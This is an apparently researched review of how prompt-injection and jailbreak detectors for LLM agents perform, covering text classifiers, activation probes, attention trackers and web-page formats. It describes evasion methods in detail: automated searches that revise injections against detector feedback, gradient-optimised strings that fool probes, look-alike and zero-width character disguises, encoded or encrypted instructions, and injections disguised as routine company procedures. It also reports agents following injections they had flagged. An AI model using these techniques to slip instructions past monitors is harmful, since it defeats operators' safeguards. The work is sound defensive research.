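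The study also tested LLM Guard, an open toolkit whose injection scanner runs version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, and did not retrain it. On the NotInject set, it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and one of 339 at 5%. On Qualifire, it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, more than any detector in the table. The results on the two sets differ so much that either one alone would mislead a buyer.

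Results differ widely even among sets of confusing harmless prompts. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a ProtectAI detector on another such set and found that it caught 62.5% of injections at a 5% false-positive rate. Training labels also affect results. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 36.7% of plainly harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% of the jailbreaks and 97.4% of the harmful requests.

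Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration causes much of the trouble at low false-positive rates. A calibrated detector gives probabilities that match how often it is right. The usual correction, temperature scaling, stretches or compresses all the scores together, which can help an operator who must set a threshold in advance. But it can't improve the rates in the table, because they depend only on the order of the scores, which scaling doesn't change. LLM Guard has trouble on the NotInject test because it scored several harmless prompts higher than every attack.

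Combining an encoder with written rules helped a little. Akinrele and Gowda's score adds points for structures such as attempts to replace earlier instructions or imitate a system message, and subtracts points when a text seems only to discuss such attacks. Combining the most detailed version with RoBERTa raised the catch rate at 1% false positives from 11% to 28% on NotInject and from 10% to 12% on Qualifire, but lowered macro-F1 on NotInject from 0.64 to 0.61. The more dependable benefit is that a reviewer can see which rule fired.

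### Attackers who learn from the detector

None of these test sets contained text that somebody had revised after a detector caught it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested attackers who can make such revisions. Besides DataSentinel, Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors that inspect text for injections: ProtectAI's, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a closed Google product.

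Nasr and colleagues' threat model has three levels of access. An attacker may have the complete model with its weights, see its output and scores, or see only its output. At every level, the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They chose these assumptions to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, and leave the question of how much effort that takes to later work.

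Against the detectors they used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Each round of the search works as follows:

1. The program picks earlier attempts from a database, including some of the best.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads those attempts and their results, and writes new candidates.
3. The program runs each candidate against the agent with the detector in place.
4. A second model scores the candidate from 1 to 10 according to how close it came to the attacker's goal. The search also receives the detector's confidence score and whether it flagged the text.
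5. The program stores the candidate with this feedback, and the next round begins.

The search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows the results for the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template. The last column covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success |
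|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The paper's text reports that the search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and its detailed results give 90%, 94% and 90%. PIGuard was the most resistant, but the search still succeeded against it in 71% of scenarios. A test using only the fixed attack would have missed this weakness, because PIGuard stopped that attack every time.

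PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. ProtectAI's detector reduced task completion as much and gave less protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining resistance would last if the detectors were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Prompt Guard was the only one of the four that barely affected ordinary tasks, but it did little to reduce the success of either attack.

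The success rate also depended on the agent's own model. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 75% with Prompt Guard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise these rates.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a company procedure, a routine notification or a step needed to finish the user's task, and never told the agent to ignore anything. Such text resembles real office messages, so any detection threshold strict enough to catch it would also flag many of those messages.

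ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are public, so a real attacker can also run a copy of one to get its confidence score. Feedback from the victim's agent is harder to get. An attacker targeting an assistant that reads private mail might learn only whether an expected message arrived.

People succeeded with less feedback than the search had. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote injections by hand and watched the agent respond, without being told which defences, if any, were present. They produced 123 successful injections against the detectors even in the strictest setting. The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios, some with defences other than detectors. At least one person succeeded in every shared scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% and the best single participant in 75%.

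In two of the contest's scenarios, a higher share of submissions succeeded with a detector in place than without one. In one, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with Prompt Guard. In the other, 2.9% succeeded without ProtectAI's detector and 4.8% with it. The detectors are unlikely to have helped the attackers. The same people could attempt the defended and undefended versions, and may have reused text that had already worked. Each comparison also covers only one task, so the rates are weak evidence of how much a detector slows attackers down.

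Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks continued to get past the agent and every detector they tested, even with several guardrails combined. But they ran their systematic tests on one defence at a time, and their detailed results contain no success rates for combinations. The finding shows that stacking detectors doesn't make a system secure, but operators can't use it to estimate how many more attempts an attacker would need to get past a second detector as well.

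They still recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results support a modest version of that claim. ProtectAI's detector halved the success of the fixed attack and PIGuard eliminated it, while Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the detectors increased the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5. The extra failed attempts give an operator who watches the alarms more chances to notice the attack.

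As of late 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated the results on these four detectors, and the detectors' developers don't seem to have replied. Later work has mostly adopted the method. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) applies it to agents that browse the web. Its test first tries an injection already found on a page. After each failure, one model diagnoses what went wrong and another revises the text. The agent is reset to the same state before every attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for defences that check actions.

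Results from such studies are hard to compare. Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce few earlier adaptive attacks because usable implementations were missing. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures from their study to rank defences, since the tests differed between defences. The success rates of 90% and above are strong evidence that a determined attacker can beat these classifiers, but much weaker evidence about which classifier to choose.

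## Detectors that read the protected model's internal activity

The same instruction can be helpful in one task and hostile in another, but a text classifier usually receives a suspect passage without the user's request. The protected model processes both together, so some detectors examine its internal activity as it does so.

### Hidden states, attention and three detectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In one recent Qwen model, this list has 2,048 numbers. Later layers mix in more information from the surrounding text, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

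Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the tokens read so far. The more attention a token gets, the more it contributes to the next hidden state.

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. It is usually the same logistic regression that some text classifiers use, applied to a hidden state *h*:

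*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* · *h* means multiplying each number in the hidden state by its learned weight and adding the results. PIShield, a probe from 2025, reads the last token of the prompt at a single layer. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, rebuilt it for two newer models. They fitted a probe at every layer to 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, then kept the one that did best on another 170 pairs. The best layer was the 24th in one model and the 20th in the other.

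Attention Tracker measures how much attention stays on the original instruction. Certain heads tend to shift their attention from the user's task to an injected one, and the operator finds them by comparing 30 normal sentences with 30 simple injections. At the last token of the prompt, each of these heads gets a focus score,

focus = *A*(task) / (*A*(task) + *A*(external text)),

where *A* is the attention on that part of the prompt. The detector's score is 1 minus the average focus. Suppose a head puts 0.12 of its attention on the task and 0.04 on a document. Its focus is 0.75, so it contributes a score of 0.25. If an injection changes these amounts to 0.05 and 0.15, the focus falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 0.75.

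TaskTracker, one of the defences in the email contest, measures how far a tool result moves the model from its normal state. It subtracts two hidden states, each taken at the last token:

Δ = *h*(request and tool result) − *h*(request alone).

A classifier trained on examples with and without injections then decides whether the difference is abnormal.

These detectors cannot follow instructions, because they only do arithmetic on numbers. But those numbers come from the protected model, which can follow instructions, so an attacker who changes how the model processes a text also changes what the detector reads. To evade detection, the attacker needs text that makes the model act on the injection while its internal activity still looks normal to the detector. The detector's strength depends on how hard it is to create such text.

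### Telling hostile instructions from harmless ones

Many detectors treat any instruction in a tool result as an attack. This causes false alarms when the instruction is legitimate, such as a grammar checker advising a writing assistant to simplify its sentences. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the task, those with one that supports it, and those with no instruction.

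AlignSentinel measures how much each token of the tool result attends to each token of the user's request. Hostile instructions tend to attend less to the request. Each pair of tokens has a list of attention values, one for each head in each layer. The simpler version averages these lists and passes the result to a small neural network. The better version processes each list separately before averaging, which preserves more detail.

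Jia and colleagues tested the detector on simulated agents in eight domains, such as coding and shopping. The table gives the range across domains for indirect injections, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model.

| Detector | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 70% to 100% |
| TaskTracker's method | 1% to 37% | 10% to 39% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% to 15% | 1% to 49% |
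| Encoder trained on AlignSentinel's data | 0% to 3% | 0% to 17% |
| AlignSentinel, better version | 0% | 0% to 1% |

The encoder reads only text, yet it missed at most 5% of attacks in six of the eight domains. AlignSentinel's training data may therefore explain much of its lead over Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections. Attention made a clearer difference for direct injections. The same encoder missed up to 72% of those attacks in one domain, while AlignSentinel missed almost none.

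GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, which probably made the test easier. On 100 examples from an outside benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, the better version flagged up to 6% of harmless inputs and missed up to 5% of attacks, depending on the protected model. The simpler version missed none but flagged between 3% and 15% of harmless inputs. AlignSentinel produced these rates by picking the most probable class, not by applying a threshold fixed in advance.

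AEGIS, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, does use such a threshold. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates instructions from ordinary information:

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_instruction − μ_information).

Each μ is the average hidden state for one kind of text, and Σ measures how much the hidden states of instructions vary. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences that depend only on how an instruction is worded. AEGIS calculates this score at several middle layers and adds the results. It needs only about 200 harmless and 200 hostile examples.

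Chen and colleagues set the threshold to allow 5% false positives on harmless training data. In tests with Qwen3-4B, AEGIS flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs and missed at most 0.2% of attacks of each of eight types. The 2.9% figure comes from the paper's results table and fits the reported accuracy of about 98.5%, while the paper's text gives 0.29%, which does not fit. With Llama 3.1 8B, AEGIS flagged 2% of harmless inputs and missed up to 3.9% of attacks.

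Two of the eight attack types were also in the training data. The tests used OpenPromptInjection, which, as Jia and colleagues point out, contains no harmless instructions. AEGIS might therefore flag harmless instructions, such as the grammar checker's advice, despite its low false-positive rate in these tests.

### Presence, compliance and format

A model can process an injection without following it, and a detector may respond more strongly to one of these events than to the other. Gupta and Tembey tested this in October 2026 with five internal signals and two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model, they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, all in the same prompt template. A language model counted an attack as successful if the response materially followed the injected instruction.

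The table gives the AUROC for separating successful attacks from harmless inputs, followed by the AUROC for unsuccessful attacks.

| Signal | What it looks for | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | an injection in the prompt | 0.64, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| J-Lens | attack-related concepts in the hidden states | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.52, 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | attention moving away from the task | 0.95, 0.69 | 0.89, 0.64 |
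| Role probe | external text that the model represents like a system message | 0.82, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | an injection in the latest tool result | 0.87, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace in the hidden states but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace but influences the answer more. PIShield had the highest overall AUROC on Gemma, at 0.94, but on Qwen it detected successful attacks only modestly better than chance.

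Other work supports the distinction. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which a probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly on six models. Its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.71, while probes trained to predict success averaged 0.95. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), the source of the exposure probe, examined 634 steps in which a tool result contained an injection and the probe flagged it. In 47% of them, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to act defensively. One proposal is to make the agent reason about the risk before continuing when the probe raises an alarm.

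The October comparison gives weaker evidence about why the signals differ. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded, all made by adding a similar claim of authority. These versions account for 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal could seem to track success when it partly tracks that wording. The researchers also adapted all five methods to one template, and the scores can depend strongly on the template.

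A probe might also learn to respond to the format of the answer. The last hidden state before the answer contains information about what the model will write. If most injections in the training data are requests for one-word replies while most of the users' tasks are requests for summaries, a probe could learn to detect upcoming short replies. It would then flag harmless requests for one-word replies and miss injections that leave the format unchanged. Gupta and Tembey did not test this explanation.

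Other studies have found similar shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes one in its title. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that differences in length, position or visual appearance could explain a probe's near-perfect score. Training on pairs of inputs that differ only in the injection should remove many of these clues.

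### Attacks optimised against the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested what happens when an attacker targets the detector directly. Their June 2026 study concerns jailbreaks, but the detectors read the same kinds of internal signal. The attacker has the protected model's weights, the detector, and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect each of them. An automated search then looks for added text that minimises

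(1 − λ) × *L*_jailbreak + λ × *L*_evasion.

The first term is low when the model is likely to begin a compliant answer, and the second is low when the detector's evidence looks harmless. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to allow 5% false positives on 200 harmless prompts. They then tested the detectors on 500 harmless prompts and 500 optimised attacks. In the table, the first figure is the share of attacks caught, and the second is the estimated share that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

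| Detector | What it reads | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | similarity to the hidden states of refusals | 4%, 78% | 0%, 90% |
| SaP | whether a hidden state lies in a "safe" region | 0%, 62% | 0%, 92% |
| HSF | the last layer's hidden states | 28%, 48% | 0%, 90% |
| GradSafe | gradients | 12%, 50% | 0%, 81% |
| MTK, the proposed remedy | neighbouring prompts at every layer | 76%, 17% | 85%, 13% |

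The first four detectors check a limited set of features, so the search can make those features look harmless while the rest of the model's activity still produces the forbidden answer. MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, follows the prompt through all the layers:

1. The operator stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, MTK ranks all 1,600 by distance at each layer and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones.
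3. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags an unusual sequence of ranks.

Harmless prompts should stay close to other harmless prompts through all the model's layers. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

MTK held up much better, but its test was also harder for the attacker. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the search had to use approximations, such as moving hidden states closer to the harmless examples. Across 27 settings on Llama 2, at most 19% of attempts both succeeded and escaped detection. This is good evidence that MTK resists these particular attacks, but a trial-and-error search wouldn't need gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt near harmless neighbours at every layer. With the threshold set strictly enough for a 0.1% false-positive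 rate, MTK also caught only 19% of jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to it.

Similar attacks on injection detectors have been less thorough. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for ProtectAI's text classifier. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught every ordinary injection. After a search optimised a short string to evade the probe, it caught only 47.5%, and the model still followed the injections. The same string reduced the text classifier's catch rate only from 62.5% to 60%. Using both detectors would therefore have reduced the damage from this attack, but the search targeted only the probe.

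Jia and colleagues also attacked AlignSentinel using its own scores, with 50 search steps per example. AlignSentinel then missed between 5% and 8% of attacks, up from zero. The optimised injections also worked less often on the undefended models, with success rates falling from 41–49% to 17–20%. This suggests that evading the detector does conflict with controlling the model, but a 50-step search is weak evidence about attackers who search for longer, and the MTK tests used 1,000 steps.

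Chen and colleagues did not test any attacks designed to evade AEGIS. They prove that small changes to the hidden states can't alter some of its verdicts, but the proof covers only harmless inputs that AEGIS has correctly allowed. It therefore limits how easily someone could cause a false alarm, but doesn't rule out making an attack look harmless.

### Cost and access

A linear probe adds very little computation, because the protected model has to compute the hidden states anyway. Probes are therefore attractive as a fast first check before a slower one. AEGIS added about 120 milliseconds per input in its developers' tests, compared with under 10 for small text classifiers and over 1,000 for a language-model judge.

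Attention scores can be slower to compute than probes. The fast software that usually runs language models doesn't return the full table of attention weights, so Gupta and Tembey had to use a slower method for Attention Tracker. Their version of J-Lens also reads the first 20 tokens of the answer, so it can't block a response before the model starts writing.

These detectors need access to the model's internals, so only companies running an open-weight model on their own machines and developers serving their own closed models can use them. The optimised attacks also need the weights, so they are easiest to prepare against open models, where these detectors are easiest to install. Keeping the probe secret may help, but an attacker with the same open model could train a similar probe and practise on that.

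## When the detector and the protected model read different text

An activation probe reads what the protected model is processing, but a detector outside the model usually inspects a copy of the text, which software may have cleaned, shortened or converted. If *x* is the original content, the detector receives *f*(*x*) and the model receives *g*(*x*). The detector can protect the model only if *f*(*x*) preserves every instruction that the model could find in *g*(*x*). Better training or thresholds will not help the detector catch an instruction that is missing from its copy.

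### Characters and tokens

Computers store each character as a number. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, includes many characters that look alike, such as some Latin and Cyrillic letters. It also includes zero-width characters, which take up no visible space. A rule that searches for a word compares the numbers, so one substituted or inserted character can prevent a match. A large language model can often still read the word, because its training text contained many misspelled and oddly typed words.

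The usual defence is to normalise the text before inspection. NFKC, a common Unicode method, turns full-width letters and joined letters into ordinary ones. It doesn't turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones or remove most zero-width characters, so a guardrail also needs a table of look-alikes and a filter for invisible characters. Both can damage legitimate text, because Russian emails contain real Cyrillic letters, and Persian spelling and some emoji depend on zero-width characters. Operators can limit the damage by converting look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

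Normalisation is meant to prevent a mismatch between the text the detector reads and the text the model reads, but it can also cause one. If a guardrail removes invisible characters before inspection but sends the original text to the model, any instruction carried by those characters reaches the model without being inspected. The guardrail should therefore either send the cleaned text to the model or inspect both versions.

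If a field has a fixed format, such as a web address, software can parse it and give the guard only the parsed value. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) found that this cut one attack's success rate from 53% to 0%, although attackers could still choose misleading values.

The detector and the protected model can also split the same characters into different tokens, because each has its own tokeniser. An unusual character may break a familiar word into fragments that the detector rarely saw in training. Some tokenisers also discard information. The "uncased" version of DistilBERT, a small encoder, converts all text to lower case, so capital letters can't affect its score. A detector can't simply use the protected model's tokens, because it was trained with a different vocabulary. Normalisation removes some of these differences, and training on disguised examples can make the rest less harmful.

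### Encoded and encrypted content

An encoding such as Base64 rewrites text in different characters by a public rule. Many language models can decode the text themselves or call a tool that does. A text classifier receives only a string of unfamiliar fragments unless the guardrail decodes the text first and inspects both versions.

Decoded text may contain another encoded passage, so the software should repeat the decoding. It also needs limits on depth and size, or an attacker could keep it running indefinitely. File attachments and long identifiers can look like encoded text, so apparent encoding is not by itself evidence of an attack. Automatic decoding covers only the encoding rules that its developer anticipated.

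Encryption is harder to handle because reversing it requires a key. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) describes a technique that hides instructions until a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for running code, decrypts them. A detector that receives only the encrypted text can't read the instructions, so the guardrail has to inspect the decrypted text before the model acts on it.

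Before a model runs, software may join several documents, cut long ones, and place tool results inside a template. To scan the exact model input, a detector must inspect the text after the last of these steps. This can reveal an instruction whose parts looked harmless in separate fields, but the assembled text also contains formatting and developer instructions that the detector may mistake for signs of an attack.

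### Disguised and reformatted text in PIDS-Bench

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim measured both problems on seven detectors. They trained three of them, a word-frequency classifier and the encoders DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on 27,093 texts. They tested the other four as released: version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, another injection classifier called DeBERTa-PI, the larger Prompt Guard 2, and the safeguard model Llama Guard 3-1B.

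The disguise test contains 405 attacks with letters replaced by digits, look-alike characters or zero-width characters. The over-defence test contains 1,472 harmless texts that resemble attacks. Of these, 872 come from public collections and discuss subjects such as security or system prompts. Shire and Kim wrote the other 600 for the test. The last column of the table covers harmless texts in altered formats.

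| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | Collected harmless texts flagged | Purpose-written harmless texts flagged | Reformatted harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 96.5% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 98.7% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 90.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97.0% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
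| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 32.4% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 48.4% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

The high catch rates in the first three rows are weak evidence of how well detectors catch new disguises, because the training data contained the same kinds of disguise as the test. The results for the released detectors are more informative. ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8% of all attacks in the main test and 90.6% of the disguised ones, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9% and 32.4%, so these disguises don't seem to have made much difference. However, Shire and Kim did not run the detectors on the same attacks without the disguises, and no attacker revised a disguise after a detector caught it.

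Over-defence was a larger problem. On ordinary test data, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless texts, but it flagged nearly a third of the collected texts in the over-defence test. No threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher brought the false-positive rate on the collected texts below 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word frequencies or 27.7% for DistilBERT. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of all the texts in the over-defence test a score of at least 0.9, so these were not borderline cases.

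The plain rules that Shire and Kim included for reference had the same fault. They caught 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless texts that resemble attacks.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless examples with security-related wording to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected texts. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the purpose-written texts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the collected texts. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to the false-positive rate on the collected texts. These results support the suspicion that PIGuard's similar training partly taught it to recognise a style of test sentence. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resemble the collected texts, which might work better.

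The collected texts may also differ from the training data in a way unrelated to security. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased the public texts used as harmless training examples, while the over-defence test includes real user messages copied word for word. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of texts from a collection absent from its harmless training data, compared with 18.3% and 4.7% from two collections that had appeared there in paraphrased form. The classifiers may therefore have learned to associate a language model's polished wording with harmlessness, though Shire and Kim did not test this.

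A further test used attacks and harmless texts from medicine, law, finance and programming. Two detectors each did poorly in one field, which an average over all four would not show. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% in programming. The word-frequency classifier caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, but it flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, compared with at most 1.2% of harmless texts in the other fields.

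When Shire and Kim reformatted harmless texts, DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of those placed inside JSON, 79.6% of those surrounded by other text, and 91.8% of those put after a prefix resembling a system prompt. The original texts came from the over-defence test, where DeBERTa had flagged 38.3% overall, so the new formats roughly doubled an already high rate. Tool results often reach a model as JSON, so an operator who scans the complete model input should also use harmless inputs in that format to set the threshold.

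All of these tests use single English messages. The over-defence set deliberately concentrates difficult cases, so its false-positive rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. DeBERTa has a much lower false-positive rate on ordinary test data, but even at that rate, only 7% of its alarms would be real if one input in 1,000 were an attack.

### Long documents and the cost of windows

Many encoder classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, while the protected model may read tens of thousands. If the software truncates a 20,000-token document to fit the detector, only 2.6% of it is inspected. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which detectors with such limits missed instructions spread across a long input, though the protected model could still piece them together.

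The usual defence is to divide the document into overlapping windows and inspect each one. For a document of *L* tokens, a window of *w* tokens and a step of *s* tokens between window starts, the number of windows is

*N* = ⌈(*L* − *w*) / *s*⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With *L* = 20,000, *w* = 512 and *s* = 256,

*N* = ⌈19,488 / 256⌉ + 1 = ⌈76.125⌉ + 1 = 78.

The first 77 windows end at token 19,968, so one more window has to cover the last 32 tokens. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese text, handles this by adding a window aligned with the end of the document.

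With this overlap, any passage of up to 256 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. Without overlap, 40 windows would be enough, but a boundary could split a short instruction between two windows. Overlap doesn't help when parts of an instruction are too far apart to fit in one window.

The software must then combine the window scores. C-HAT-Bench averages them, which suits a property spread throughout a text. But an injection may occupy only one window, and averaging can hide it. If that window scores 0.99 and the other 77 score 0.01, the average is about 0.02. Injection detectors therefore often use the highest score, so they flag the document if any window exceeds the threshold.

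The highest score keeps the attack visible, but it also gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless window has a false-positive rate *p* and the errors are independent, the rate for a whole document is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

At a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a harmless 20,000-token document split into 78 overlapping windows has a chance of 1 − 0.99^78, or about 54%, of triggering an alarm. With 40 windows and no overlap, the chance is about 33%. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives 98% for 402 windows.

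In practice, errors are correlated because neighbouring windows share half their text, and a document about computer security may trigger many alarms while most other documents trigger none. If the errors coincided perfectly, only 1% of documents would be flagged. The true rate probably lies between 1% and 54%, and an operator can find it only by testing whole documents.

To keep the rate for the document at a target *q* under the independence assumption, the rate per window must be

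*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*N*).

For *q* = 1% and 78 windows, *p* is about 0.013%, or one false alarm in roughly 7,800 harmless windows. Measuring such a small rate takes a large test set, and a threshold strict enough to achieve it would miss more attacks. The required threshold also changes with document length, so one that works for short emails may fail on long reports.

Larger windows give a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but they surround each injection with more ordinary text. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found this trade-off on inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, such as academic papers and email threads. Detectors missed more attacks with larger windows and raised more false alarms with smaller ones, and no detector kept both errors low.

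### One web page in several forms

A web page is written in HTML, which contains the visible text along with comments, hidden elements and layout instructions. A browser turns this into the page a person sees. An AI agent may receive Markdown, which keeps the text and simple formatting, or an accessibility tree, the structured list of page elements that browsers build for screen readers. Some agents receive only a screenshot. A detector that scans the HTML may flag hidden text that never reaches the agent, and one that scans the Markdown may miss text that appears in the screenshot.

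*BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity with Purdue and Rutgers universities, compares these views. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites, and a language model rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy. The main test used 9,175 pairs, with each page in three text forms.

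The table gives each detector's F1, followed by its false-positive rate. All the models except BrowseSafe-Guard are general language models prompted as judges.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983, 1.4% | 0.933, 7.4% | 0.930, 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916, 14.3% | 0.913, 15.1% | 0.916, 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893, 21.0% | 0.890, 21.2% | 0.897, 19.1% |
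| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889, 22.7% | 0.901, 19.2% | 0.907, 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882, 25.3% | 0.895, 21.0% | 0.874, 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.780, 48.4% | 0.718, 28.8% | 0.784, 39.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but lower on Markdown and the accessibility tree. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on HTML and the accessibility tree but higher on Markdown. Across seventeen detectors, the HTML and Markdown rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.79 (1 is complete agreement), which means that roughly one pair of detectors in ten changes order. The strongest judges differed little in F1, but GPT-5.4 nano lost six points between HTML and Markdown.

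Screenshots caused larger changes. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell to 0.375, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 0.832 on its best text form to 0.787. A model that scores well on page text therefore may not protect an agent that works from images.

A detector can also catch different attacks in different text forms of the same page. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of injections using the single best text form and 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three forms counted. But it flagged 35% of harmless accessibility trees, so the combined check would flag at least that share of harmless pages. Checking several forms makes sense when the agent might read any of them. If the agent reads only one, alarms from the others may concern text that can't affect it.

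The benchmark probably understates the effect of converting pages. Its developers tried to keep only pairs in which the injection survived in all four forms, and moved or discarded injections that did not. The test therefore mostly measures how formatting affects detection, and largely excludes cases where the detector's copy lacks the injection. The check may have missed some, since the data still list 246 injections in HTML comments, which a screenshot normally wouldn't show. Selection also favours some detectors, because a language-model classifier found many of the candidate pages and GPT-5.5 was one of three models used to determine which pages contained an injection.

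Even the same model can flag a page when asked to detect injections and still follow the injection when acting as an agent. Fifteen of the models also acted as agents, with a user task to complete on each attacked page. They followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

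A separate check can therefore add protection even if the protected model performs it. The two tests used different prompts in separate runs, so the 74% figure doesn't mean that the models recognised the attack while working. The count of followed injections also included partial compliance, such as adopting a format that only the injection requested, and the agents had instructions not to pause for confirmation.

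BrowseSafe-Guard began as a small Qwen language model but returns only a score. It scores text in overlapping 512-token windows and uses the highest score, with a separate threshold for each page form. In another test, it screened each Markdown page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it, so the detector and the agent received the same text. It blocked 94.5% of pages that contained the original injections.

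With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, an attacker who could revise the injection succeeded in 84.2% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 93.6% without it. The detector made more difference over the first eight attempts, cutting the success rate from 78.9% to 60.4%. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed on clean pages from 97.9% to 91.2%. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 used pages that the detector had inspected and passed.

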